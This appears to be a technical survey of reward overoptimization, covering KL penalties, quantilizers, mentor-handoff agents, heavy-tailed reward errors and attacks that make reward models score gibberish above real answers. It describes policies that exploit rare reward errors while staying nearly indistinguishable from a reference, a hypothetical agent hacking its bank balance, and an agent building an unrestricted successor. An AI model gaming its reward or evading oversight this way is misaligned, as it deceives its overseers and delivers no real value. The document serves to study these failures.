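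Models trained on the same data may also share the same errors. If every member learned from web text that a teacher's line is sometimes blank, the minimum would keep that behavior. Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse it where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant kind of hypothesis. There is some evidence from simpler tasks that ensembles help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda cite a 2019 experiment by Menda and colleagues in which an imitator that deferred to the demonstrator when its ensemble disagreed enough proved more robust.

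*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a related method that combines several already trained models. The combined system either answers or abstains, and its risk is competitive with that of the safest models in the group, even if nobody knows which those are. The method only requires sampling from the models and computing the probability each gives to an answer.

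*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant of the procedure. It draws an answer from the average of $n$ models and accepts it with a probability equal to the mean of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the mean of all $n$. If it rejects the answer, it tries again, up to $R$ tries in total. When $s = 1$, the chance of producing a particular answer in one try is the lowest probability that any model gives it, which is the pessimistic imitator's rule applied to whole answers. Over $R$ tries, the chance is at most $R$ times that.

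Taking the minimum over whole answers leads to fewer abstentions than taking it token by token, because two models' disagreements about individual tokens can cancel out. Kalai and colleagues still need their safe models to give appreciable probability to some of the same answers. The variant also abstains less often because, if all $R$ tries fail, it flips a coin and may return one of the answers it rejected. The simple limit of $R$ times the minimum doesn't cover those answers.

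Other researchers put the pessimism into the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a KL penalty greatly improved policies trained on an ordinary reward model, but that policies trained on a pessimistic reward model did better without the penalty. This approach addresses rewards that overrate unfamiliar answers, but it doesn't correct errors in the reference.

### Agents that hand control to a mentor

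A more recent theoretical paper, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), keeps the idea of asking for help but drops the KL limit. It studies an agent that maximizes reward most of the time and hands control to a trusted mentor when its expected reward falls too low. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses about the world include rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is large. After a long period of good rewards, the agent therefore expects that trying something new could raise its reward only slightly but might lower it a great deal.

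The proof uses the twin construction to show that simple unprecedented events, which gave the optimizer its opportunity in Theorem 1, stop it here. For every hypothesis about the world, there is a twin in which the world behaves identically until $E$ happens and then gives a reward of $-L$ forever. If $E$ is simple and has never happened, no data count against this twin. Let $p$ be the weight of such hypotheses when $E$ happens. The agent's expected reward is then at most $1 - (L+1)p$, which is $-1$ or lower if $p$ is at least $2/(L+1)$. At $-1$, a mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen show that if $L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$ for a certain constant $C$, the optimizing part of the agent never brings about $E$ before a mentor has done so.

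The protection requires a larger $L$ as events become more complex. If $K(E)$ is 20 bits and $C$ is 10, $L$ must be about a billion. Ebtekar and Cohen's limit on the number of safety handovers is proportional to $L$. If the agent discounts future rewards by 1 percent per step and the true environment starts with a weight of $2^{-100}$, the limit for that $L$ is about 7 trillion steps.

The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times, so that it can learn strategies it wouldn't try itself. At step $t$ it does this with probability $t^{-1/3}$, for a number of steps that grows with $\ln t$. With the same discounting, mentors would be in control about 70 percent of the time around the millionth step and about 25 percent around the billionth. This share approaches zero over time, and the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all times.

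Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, like the pessimistic imitator, is not computable. It also treats good and bad novelty alike, so it can't reach a simple, beneficial outcome that no mentor has achieved. A mentor may take over only after other policies have created a situation the mentor can't handle. Ebtekar and Cohen also point out that the agent might build a successor without the same restrictions, and that a mentor who takes over the original agent may be powerless to stop it.

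Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume that if a mentor says an action is safe in one situation, it is probably safe in similar ones. Each action has some chance of avoiding an irreparable error, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these chances over time, aiming to do nearly as well as the mentor. This approach uses a measure of similarity instead of the list of all computable hypotheses. For the traders, the agent's safety would depend on how well the designers judged whether a closed exchange is similar to a quiet trading day.

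## Why a KL limit does not contain heavy-tailed reward errors

Even if the reference distribution gives every action exactly the probability that trusted people would, the proxy reward still contains errors, and an optimizer with a small KL budget can exploit them. How far it can raise the average error depends on how quickly large errors become rare under the reference. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an optimizer with a budget of 0.01 nats can raise the average by at most 0.14 standard deviations. For some other distributions, the same budget puts no limit on the increase.

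### Heavy and light tails

Write $\bar F(x)$ for the probability that the reward error $X$ is greater than $x$ when the reference chooses the action. Kwa and colleagues use the standard definition, under which $X$ is heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{\lambda x}\,\bar F(x) = \infty \quad\text{for every } \lambda > 0.$$

As $x$ increases, $e^{\lambda x}$ grows while $\bar F(x)$ shrinks. For a heavy-tailed error, the growth wins in the end no matter how small $\lambda$ is. If it fails to win for some positive $\lambda$, the error is light-tailed. Four examples show how much difference this makes:

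| Distribution of the error | Chance above 10 | Chance above 100 | Chance above 1,000 | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | $8\times10^{-24}$ | $10^{-2174}$ | $10^{-217{,}151}$ | light |
| Exponential, mean 1 | $5\times10^{-5}$ | $4\times10^{-44}$ | $5\times10^{-435}$ | light |
| Lognormal (e to the power of a standard normal) | 0.011 | $2\times10^{-6}$ | $2\times10^{-12}$ | heavy |
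| Pareto, $\bar F(x) = x^{-3}$ for $x \ge 1$ | 0.001 | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-9}$ | heavy |

The exponential distribution is the borderline case, but its tail is light. For rate 1 and $\lambda = 1/2$, the product $e^{\lambda x}\Pr(X > x)$ is $e^{-x/2}$, which goes to zero. Any tail that falls more slowly than every exponential is heavy.

*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post that preceded the paper by Kwa and his co-authors, gives reasons to expect heavy tails in open-ended tasks. Financial returns and wealth have heavy tails, and agents that exploit bugs in a physics simulator often produce values thousands of times larger than normal. Whether the reward models used for chatbots have heavy tails has to be measured.

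### What a KL budget guarantees when tails are light

For light tails, the guarantee comes from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. For any function $g$ of the action,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[g] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{g}\right].$$

The inequality follows from the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective. If $g$ is the reward and $\beta = 1$, the objective is at most $\ln Z$ for any policy, where $Z$ is the average of $e^g$ under the reference.

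Now let $\mu$ be the average error under the reference, let $D$ be the policy's KL divergence, and choose $g = \lambda(X - \mu)$ for some positive $\lambda$. Dividing by $\lambda$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X] - \mu \;\le\; \frac{D}{\lambda} + \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{\lambda(X-\mu)}\right].$$

An error is sub-Gaussian with scale $s$ if the logarithm on the right is at most $\lambda^2 s^2/2$ for every $\lambda$. Roughly, this means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The right-hand side is then at most $D/\lambda + \lambda s^2/2$, which is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2D}/s$. The result is

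$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X] - \mu \;\le\; s\sqrt{2D}.$$

For normal errors, no better bound exists, because shifting the whole distribution up by $m$ standard deviations gives a KL divergence of exactly $m^2/2$ nats. Errors with mean zero and absolute value at most $A$ are sub-Gaussian with scale $A$. *TeamTR* (2026) uses that case to bound how much one training update can improve the expected return of a team of language models.

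The bound also applies to quantilizers. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) states it for conditioning on an event, where the divergence is at most minus the logarithm of the event's probability. Keeping the top fraction $q$ is an example of such conditioning, so it raises the mean of a sub-Gaussian error by at most $s\sqrt{2\ln(1/q)}$. For $q = 0.01$, this limit is 3.03 standard deviations. The largest possible increase for normal errors is 2.67 standard deviations, which occurs when the quantilizer ranks actions by error alone.

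The guarantee is weaker for exponential errors than for normal ones. The average of $e^{\lambda X}$ is $1/(1-\lambda)$ when $\lambda$ is below 1 and infinite otherwise, so the proof can only use values of $\lambda$ below 1. The largest possible rise in the average error is about 2.1 with a KL budget of 1 nat, 12.6 with 10 nats and 105 with 100 nats, compared with 1.4, 4.5 and 14.1 for normal errors. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) finds the same pattern in its bounds on reward, which grow with the square root of the KL divergence for sub-Gaussian rewards and in proportion to the divergence for sub-exponential rewards, whose tails resemble the exponential's.

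The proof fails for heavy tails because it requires the average of $e^{\lambda X}$ to be finite for at least one positive $\lambda$. This average is at least $e^{\lambda x}\bar F(x)$ for every $x$, and for a heavy-tailed error that product grows without limit as $x$ increases, for every positive $\lambda$. The inequality then gives no finite bound on the average error. This doesn't prove that the error can become large, since a better proof might give a finite bound.

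### A large error at almost no divergence

Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues shows that a KL limit alone cannot bound the mean of a heavy-tailed distribution. For any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, any target $M$, and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is another distribution whose mean is above $M$ and whose KL divergence from the original is below $\varepsilon$.

To prove it, we shift the error so that its average under the reference is zero, and pick a constant $c$ and a threshold $t$ larger than $c$. We then construct a new distribution by raising the total probability of errors above $t$ to $c/t$ and lowering that of the rest to $1 - c/t$, while keeping the relative probabilities within each group the same.

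For large $t$, this moves a probability of $c/t - \bar F(t)$ from errors that average less than zero to errors that are all above $t$. The average error therefore rises by at least $c - t\bar F(t)$. Because the mean is finite, $t\bar F(t)$ shrinks to zero as $t$ grows, so the rise is at least about $c$.

The divergence is the price of raising a rare event, as for the harmful act earlier, with $\bar F(t)$ as the old probability and $c/t$ as the new one:

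$$\frac{c}{t}\ln\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)} + \Big(1-\frac{c}{t}\Big)\ln\frac{1-c/t}{1-\bar F(t)}.$$

The second term goes to zero as $t$ grows. The first is at most

$$c\cdot\frac{-\ln \bar F(t)}{t},$$

since $c/t$ is less than 1. The fraction is the number of nats it takes to make an error above $t$ certain, divided by $t$, or in other words the price per unit of error. A heavy tail is one for which $\bar F(t)$ eventually exceeds $e^{-at}$ for every positive $a$, so the price per unit eventually falls below every positive $a$. The divergence goes to zero while the average stays up by $c$. Since $c$ can be any number, the theorem follows.

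With $c = 10$, the four distributions give these figures:

| Distribution of the error | KL at $t$ = 1,000 (nats) | KL at $t$ = 1,000,000 (nats) | Rise in the average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5,000 | 5,000,000 | 10 |
| Exponential | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
| Lognormal | 0.21 | 0.0009 | 11.6, then 10.8 |
| Pareto | 0.15 | 0.0003 | 15 |

With the Pareto error and a threshold of $t = 1{,}000$, the reference produces an error above the threshold once in a billion actions, and the new policy does so once in a hundred. The divergence is $0.01 \times \ln(10^7) + 0.99 \times \ln 0.99$, or 0.15 nats. Errors above 1,000 average 1,500, so the policy raises its average error by about 15. At $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, the policy produces errors above the threshold once in 100,000 actions. These average 1,500,000, so the increase is again about 15, but the divergence is about five hundred times smaller.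 With the exponential error, the divergence stays about the same, because each tenfold reduction in how often the policy produces extreme errors is offset by a tenfold rise in the nats each one contributes.

The average error can also grow while the divergence shrinks. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this by raising the probability to $t^{-0.8}$ instead of $c/t$. For the Pareto error, the average error rises by about 24 at $t = 10^6$, with a divergence of 0.0005 nats, and by about 1,500 at $t = 10^{15}$, with a divergence below $10^{-10}$ nats.

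Such a policy is hard to recognize from its behavior. The policy at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ gives an observer an average of 0.0003 nats of evidence per action, but nearly all of it comes from the roughly one action in 100,000 that gives 30 nats. Someone who reviews 10,000 of its actions has a 90 percent chance of seeing none that distinguish it from the reference.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that needs no threshold. A policy draws $n$ candidates, takes the one with the largest error with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise takes one at random. Suppose the errors have tail $\bar F(x) = e^{-\sqrt{x}}$, which is heavy, though less so than the Pareto. The largest of $n$ errors is then roughly $(\ln n)^2$. If $\varepsilon = 1/\ln n$, the policy's divergence from the reference stays below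 1 nat for every $n$, because best-of-$n$ diverges by less than $\ln n$ and the policy uses it only a fraction $1/\ln n$ of the time. The average error is 2 under the reference, but under the policy it is about 23 when $\ln n$ is 20 and about 203 when $\ln n$ is 200. Nobody could draw $e^{200}$ candidates, so the example is evidence about the bound and not a practical way to optimize.

### From single errors to whole answers

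Theorem 1 concerns distributions over numbers, but a language model chooses tokens. Theorem 3 of Kwa and colleagues extends the result to language models, using the facts that adding a token to a text has only one possible outcome and that the reward depends only on the finished text.

The proof multiplies the probability of every complete answer by a factor that depends only on whether its average reward is above $t$. The chain rule splits the divergence between two distributions over answers into the divergence between their rewards and the divergence between answers that have the same reward. The second part is zero because answers with the same reward get the same factor. The divergence over answers therefore equals the small number in Theorem 1. A model can always produce the new distribution one token at a time by giving each token its probability under that distribution, given the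 text so far.

Suppose, for illustration, that exactly one answer has an error above 1,000,000, that it is 18 tokens long, and that the reference gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.1. The reference then writes this answer with probability $10^{-18}$, as in the Pareto example, and the new policy writes it with probability $10^{-5}$. Its probabilities for the next token of that answer, when all the previous ones have already appeared, are:

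| Token | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Policy | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The policy hardly steers toward the answer. It behaves like the reference until the answer's first few tokens appear by chance, and then it finishes the sequence.

A real language model has a limited context, so it can produce only finitely many texts. Its rewards therefore have a maximum and can't strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if its values are large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits them well. The largest error the reward model can make determines the smallest KL divergence needed for a given gain. If the Pareto error stopped at a little over 1,000, a gain of around 10 would still require only about 0.15 nats.

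Corollary 1 covers the true utility $V$. If $V$ is light-tailed, Theorem 2, a qualitative version of the Donsker–Varadhan bound, implies that the most utility the policy can gain shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does. The policy can therefore have unlimited proxy reward and no more utility than the reference. If $V$ is sub-Gaussian with scale 1, the policy at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ gains about 15 in proxy reward but at most 0.024 in utility. These results do not require the error to be independent of utility.

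*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* gives the example of an agent that maximizes its expected wealth. A tiny chance of hacking its bank account to show more than $10^{100}$ dollars would dominate the expectation. Doing this with probability $10^{-90}$ would add more than ten billion dollars to its expected wealth without benefiting its operators.

"Catastrophic" here means only that the optimized policy ends up with no more utility than the base model. In the discussion under *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier post in the same series, a reader objects that ending up where one started isn't much of a catastrophe. The reply is that the term echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses an ability entirely, and that a model with no more utility than the base model is no better aligned. The outcome can be much worse if harm is also heavy-tailed under the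 reference distribution. Theorem 1 applies to harm exactly as it applies to error, so a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the reference can then have an arbitrarily low average utility.

### Independent errors with light tails

Under more favorable assumptions, optimizing the proxy works. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference by $e^{U/\beta}$, and because $U = V + X$,

$$e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\, e^{X/\beta}.$$

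If utility $V$ and error $X$ are independent under the reference, the reweighting acts on each of them separately. Utility then has the same distribution as if the developers had optimized it directly, although the error also rises.

Suppose utility $V$ is normal with standard deviation 2 and error $X$ is normal with standard deviation 1. With $\beta = 1$, average utility rises by 4 and average error by 1, and the divergence is 2.5 nats, of which the error accounts for 0.5. Halving $\beta$ doubles both gains. More generally, Kwa and colleagues prove in Theorem 4 that average utility grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero. The theorem's formal statement omits independence, but they list it as an assumption in their discussion, and without it the factors for $V$ and $X$ don't separate.

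The theorem also needs lighter tails than its statement requires. Suppose $X$ is exponential with mean 1, which counts as light-tailed. The average of $e^{X/\beta}$ is finite only if $\beta$ is greater than 1, and the best policy then has an average error of $\beta/(\beta-1)$. This is 2 at $\beta = 2$, 11 at $\beta = 1.1$ and 101 at $\beta = 1.01$, while the gain in utility only approaches 4. At $\beta = 1$ and below, there is no best policy. Raising the chance of very large errors adds about one unit of reward per nat of KL, so if the penalty per nat is less than one unit, the optimizer can always improve its objective by increasing the error, without any change in utility.

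For heavy-tailed errors, the average of $e^{X/\beta}$ is infinite for every $\beta$, so the objective has no maximum, however strong the penalty. The formula for the reweighted reference then doesn't define a policy.

### Keeping only the highest rewards

Kwa and colleagues also study an optimizer without a KL penalty, which samples from the reference and keeps only actions with a proxy reward above $t$. This is a quantilizer with $q$ equal to the reference probability of those actions, so raising $t$ lowers $q$ toward zero. Its KL divergence from the reference, $-\ln q$, then grows without limit, so vanishing divergence cannot explain the failure here.

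The sum of error and utility can pass a high threshold through a large error, a large utility or some of each. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains which combination to expect. If both quantities have a density proportional to $e^{-x^2/2}$, the joint density is proportional to $e^{-25}$ for two fives and $e^{-50}$ for a ten and a zero, so a total of 10 is far more likely to come from two moderate values. If the densities are proportional to $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$, the corresponding values are $e^{-4.5}$ and $e^{-3.2}$, so a single extreme value is more likely. That value will usually come from the quantity with the heavier tail.

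Theorem 5 makes three assumptions besides independence:

- Utility has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed: the sum of two independent errors is very large about twice as often as one error is.
- The tail of utility is lighter than the tail of the error by more than a factor of $t$.

Under these assumptions, the average utility of the actions that pass the threshold returns to the reference's average as $t$ grows.

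The main step of the proof compares actions with different utilities. An action with utility $v$ passes if its error exceeds $t - v$, so conditioning on success multiplies its probability by a factor proportional to $\bar F(t-v)$. At a threshold of $t = 1{,}000$, an action with a utility of 4 is 1.012 times as likely to pass as one with a utility of 0 if the errors are Pareto, 55 times as likely if they are exponential, and about $10^{1734}$ times as likely if they are normal. With heavy-tailed errors, higher utility hardly improves an action's chance of passing, so selection hardly changes the distribution of utility. The rest of the proof shows that the other ways of passing contribute almost nothing, including a moderately large error combined with a moderately large utility, and a utility close to $t$ by itself.

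With the Pareto error and normally distributed utility (mean 0, standard deviation 2), a quantilizer that keeps about the top 0.4 percent of actions gains an average utility of 2.7. Optimizing harder reduces this gain to 1.6 when the quantilizer keeps the top 0.14 percent, and to 0.12 when it keeps the top one in a million. With exponential errors, the gain instead levels off at 4 as optimization gets stronger.

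Theorem 6 covers errors for which $\bar F(t+1)/\bar F(t)$ goes to zero, as it does for normal errors but not for exponential ones. If utility is independent of such an error and has no upper limit, the average utility of the actions that pass grows without limit.

Kwa and colleagues checked these predictions by simulating best-of-$n$ sampling for $n$ from 1 to 65,536, with 100 trials for each case. Utility had twice the standard deviation of the error, except in one case where the error's variance was infinite. With normal errors, utility kept rising. With lognormal errors and two kinds of Student's $t$ error, it generally rose at first, then started to fall at an $n$ between about 100 and 1,000. In one of these six combinations of error and utility, which paired the lighter $t$ error with a heavy-tailed utility, the peak came toward the end of the range. With errors from a Lévy distribution,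 whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, utility never rose significantly above zero.

If utility has a heavier tail than the reward error, selecting for a high proxy reward yields mostly utility. An extreme proxy reward therefore usually reflects real success in a field where successes are more extreme than measurement errors.

### When error and utility are related

Theorems 4 to 6 assume that error and utility are independent, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to be false in practice. Their counterexample shows that it isn't enough to assume only that the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of utility.

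Let the utility $V$ be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the proxy be $U = V + X$, where $X$ is the error. When $V$ is between −1 and 1, let $X$ be normal with mean 0 and variance 4. Otherwise, let $X$ be exactly 0. The proxy is then unbiased for ordinary actions, those with utility between −1 and 1, and perfect for all others. Suppose we keep only actions for which $U$ exceeds a large threshold $t$. An action with utility above 1 has no error, so its utility must itself exceed $t$, which is much rarer than a large error among the ordinary actions. Nearly all actions that pass are therefore ordinary, and their utility can't exceed 1. Kwa and his co-authors give the limit of average utility as 0, but it is 1, because the ordinary actions with the highest utility need the smallest error to pass. Either way, average utility stops growing as the threshold rises. If the errors had the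 same variance everywhere, average utility would be about a fifth of the threshold and would keep rising with it.

The error in the counterexample is never larger than in the independent case, and for the best actions it is much smaller. The success guaranteed by the theorems therefore depends on the best actions being overrated as much as ordinary ones.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study the problem without assuming that utility and error are independent. They conclude that when both are light-tailed, dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect. The counterexample has light tails throughout, so this conclusion must rest on a different measure of the effect or on conditions that exclude such cases. When utility is light-tailed and error is heavy-tailed, they give an example of overoptimization whose rate is inversely proportional to how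 heavy the tail is.

A review of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objects to the independence assumption for a more basic reason. People choose a proxy because it works in ordinary situations, and an optimizer can leave those situations. Smiling faces are a good sign of happy people until imitation faces outnumber people. An expert's opinion of a research proposal is informative until the proposal is superhuman manipulation. In such cases the error depends on which situations the optimizer has reached, so it isn't independent noise. The heavy-tail theorems therefore describe a failure that can occur even when errors are independent, and the light-tail theorems give little reassurance when errors are not.

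### Whether training finds these policies

Theorems 1 and 3 establish that bad policies with a high proxy reward and a small KL divergence exist, but not that training will produce one. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that these policies are one family of high-scoring policies among many, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence will both go to infinity, which could let utility grow as well.

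A calculation supports this expectation. With the Pareto error and a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 10$, suppose the optimizer has found the actions with errors above 1,000. Always taking one of them adds 20.7 nats of KL divergence, a penalty of 207 units of reward, but gains about 1,500 units. The optimizer would therefore take them every time, rather than once in a hundred times. Utility would then depend on how good those particular actions are, which the theorems do not address.

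Kwa and colleagues nonetheless expect catastrophic Goodhart in some situations. One is an objective that puts the average reward through a bounded function, such as a sigmoid that never exceeds 1, and subtracts the KL divergence. Once the reward term is close to its ceiling, the objective can improve further only by reducing the divergence. Every policy within 0.001 of the best possible score has a divergence of at most 0.001 nats, so if utility is sub-Gaussian, the policy's utility is at most 0.045 standard deviations above the reference's. Bounding the reward of each individual action is different because it removes the heavy tail.

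They also expect problems when developers cap the divergence or adjust the penalty to hold it near a target. In their toy model, an AI can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits errors in the reward, and how severe those exploits are. To raise its reward at a fixed divergence, it makes the exploits more severe and compensates by exploiting less often or lowering quality. When the reward is already large, lowering quality reduces the reward less. With the Pareto error, a divergence of 1 nat can produce errors above 1,000,000 about 2.7 percent of the time, for an average gain of about 40,000. Using the same nat to improve quality, which has a standard deviation of 1, would gain 1.4. An optimizer with these options uses nearly all of the allowed divergence on exploits, and quality falls back to the level of the reference.

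Training is limited because it can learn only from the actions it samples. An error above 1,000,000 occurs once in $10^{18}$ actions under the reference, so no training run will come across one by chance. A run with a million samples would typically include errors up to about 100. Raising the average error by 15 using only errors up to 100 would take at least 1.8 nats, about 6,000 times as much as the policy at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ needs. The errors that training does find also appear in its records as enormous outliers, which developers could notice. The sampling limit would be weaker for an agent that had worked out how its reward is computed, since it could produce an extreme error without having seen one before.

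Training can also reach extreme errors gradually, if each small step earns a little more reward. Kwa and colleagues show this with Pythia 1B, a small language model. They took one reward model as the true utility and added an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared in an answer. The training software adjusted the KL penalty to target a KL divergence of 0.5, and answers could be at most 256 tokens long. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual, but later its text was largely made up of that word and its proxy reward passed a billion. They caution that the result depends on the settings and that clipping the rewards would have prevented it. The error was unusually easy for training to find, because a model already uses "the" often and can always add one more.

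Zhang and colleagues tested a heavy-tailed reward that preserves the ranking of answers. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B against a small reward model and raised the size of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. With a power of 8, scores of 1, 2 and 3 become 1, 256 and 6,561. They estimated true utility with a stronger reward model that was not used in training. With the transformed scores and a KL penalty, proxy reward generally kept rising as the KL divergence grew, while estimated utility rose and then collapsed. Adding random heavy-tailed noise to the scores instead gave the same pattern, but the original scores did not.

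In those runs, the collapse came as the divergence grew. This fits the expectation that proxy reward and divergence rise together, so the runs are not examples of the policies in Theorem 1, which barely diverge from the reference. The runs also don't isolate the effect of the tail's shape. The penalty weight stayed at 1 while the largest rewards became thousands of times larger, which made the penalty relatively weaker. Multiplying a light-tailed reward by a large constant would also weaken it.

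It is unclear how far results about selection apply to training. A critic in the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* argues that the two generally differ because gradient descent is biased toward some solutions. The reply is that developers would have to engineer those biases to favor utility over error, because the training signal contains only the sum of utility and error. A second argument in the reply is that Gao and his colleagues found optimization and overoptimization proceeding at the same relative rate under reinforcement learning as under selection, so it is reasonable to assume that training does about as well as selection until someone shows otherwise.

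## What measurements of reward models show

The heavy-tail theorems apply to a reward model only if its errors have a heavy tail. Measuring the errors would require knowing the true utility, so Kwa and colleagues examined the scores instead. If the score U = V + X has a light tail, the error X usually has one too. The exception is when V and X have heavy tails that cancel each other, which the paper calls unusual. A proxy that overlooks rare disasters would be such a case, though. If a crash lowers V by 1,000,000 and the proxy misses it, X is 1,000,000 and the score looks ordinary. An optimizer gains no extra reward from such an action, but nobody could detect it by studying the scores.

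### Q-Q plots and the Hill estimator

Kwa and his co-authors tested Starling 7B-alpha and a small model built on Pythia 1.4B, two open reward models that did reasonably well on the RewardBench benchmark. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also had the chatbot Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 texts of at most 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens, and scored those with Starling. The second sample is closer to the setting of the theorems, where the reference is a language model.

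A Q-Q (quantile-quantile) plot shows each score against the value that would have the same rank in a textbook distribution. The points form a straight line if the two distributions have the same shape. If the scores have a heavy right tail, a plot against an exponential distribution keeps getting steeper toward the right. For 30,000 lognormal values, the slope would be about 2.4 between the median and the 99th percentile, and about 7.7 from there to the largest value.

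The Hill estimator takes the $k$ largest values and compares them with the next largest:

$$H_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{X_{(i)}}{X_{(k+1)}},$$

where $X_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th largest value. If the tail falls as $x^{-a}$, the estimate settles near $1/a$, which is 1/3 for the Pareto error used earlier. Analysts compute it for many values of $k$ and look for a flat stretch. With a light tail there is none, and the estimate keeps drifting toward zero as $k$ gets smaller.

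The Pythia model's scores for random tokens looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for texts that Llama wrote also looked roughly normal. Their Q-Q plot against the exponential bent downward, and the Hill estimate did not stabilize. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret. They had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, the exponential Q-Q plot had one outlier, and the Hill estimate stayed near 0.20 over part of its range and fluctuated elsewhere.

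A Hill estimate that stayed at 0.20 farther into the tail would mean a tail that falls as $x^{-5}$, which is heavy. But the top 300 of 30,000 values from an exponential distribution, which is light-tailed, would give about 0.18, so a single estimate can't distinguish the two. The exponential's estimate does fall to about 0.13 for the top 30, but an estimate from 30 values is noisy. Adding a constant to every score also changes the Hill estimate, and the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. Kwa and his co-authors conclude that Starling is probably light-tailed for their purposes, mainly because a chatbot is a more sensible reference than random tokens. Zhang, Li and colleagues likewise describe widely used open reward models as often roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

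### What sampling leaves out

A reward model accepts only finitely many inputs, so its scores can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. In practice, it matters how high the scores go and how rare the high ones are, and sampling measures both poorly.

Suppose a reward model's scores follow a normal distribution, except that one text in a million gets a score of 1,000. A sample of 30,000 texts has a 97 percent chance of containing none of these, and both plots would then look normal. But a policy that raised the frequency of these texts to one in a hundred would increase its average reward by about 10 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats from the reference distribution.

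Kwa and his co-authors therefore also searched for high-scoring inputs, using an optimization method that other researchers had developed for finding adversarial prompts. Their best input scored 2.24 with Starling. Llama's probability of writing it is $e^{-1339.7}$, which works out to about 10 nats for each of its 133 tokens. A policy that used this input 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a divergence of

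$$0.01 \times (1339.7 + \ln 0.01) \approx 13.35 \text{ nats}.$$

Its average reward would rise by about 0.02. The gain is either 0.019 or 0.026, because the printed formula and result disagree about a sign. For the same 13.35 nats, a quantilizer could keep only the top one in 630,000 of Llama's answers. If the scores were normally distributed, this would raise the average by nearly five standard deviations.

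That input is useless to an optimizer with a KL limit, but the search looked for high scores without regard to probability. The theorems concern high-scoring texts that the reference might conceivably produce. If a text with the same score had a probability of $e^{-40}$ under the reference, an optimizer that produced it 1 percent of the time would add only 0.35 nats of KL divergence. The search was also small, taking eight hours on one graphics processor. Kwa and his co-authors point out that there are more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and that they can't rule out a tail heavy enough for catastrophic Goodhart.

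### Gibberish that outscores good answers

More intensive searches have since found much higher scores in newer models. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked two Skywork reward models, one of which ranked first on RewardBench 2. They trained another model to produce high-scoring text, and its output was plainly meaningless to a human reader. The table gives the average scores for the two versions of their attack.

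| Reward model | Answers by GPT-5 | Random tokens | Optimized gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama version | 17.5 | −3.4 | 33.6 and 43.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen version | 8.1 | −7.9 | 16.9 and 14.8 |

Between 93 and 100 percent of the gibberish responses outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same question. Random tokens almost never did, so someone who tested these models only on random text would have missed the problem. In one of the attacks, the full 2,048-token responses scored over 30 on average, but only about 7 when cut to 1,792 tokens. A search limited to 133 tokens, like the one on Starling, could not have found such an input.

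These results show that large reward errors exist, but not that an optimizer with a small KL budget can reach them. The attack used no KL penalty. Its highest average score is about 2.5 times that of a good answer, whereas the policies in the theorems gain by producing errors thousands of times larger than usual. If gibberish had a divergence of 10 nats per token, a 2,048-token response would have a divergence of about 20,000 nats, and producing such a response 1 percent of the time would still add about 200. The true figure could be much lower, because the gibberish is repetitive and language models readily continue a repeated pattern, as the silent teacher did.

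Zhang, Li and colleagues ran a similar attack, with a KL penalty, on the same top-ranked reward model. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the optimized score kept rising, while the score from an independent reward model rose and then fell. The upper tail of the optimized scores also became heavier than a normal distribution's. They present this as a case of exploitation itself creating heavy-tailed rewards.

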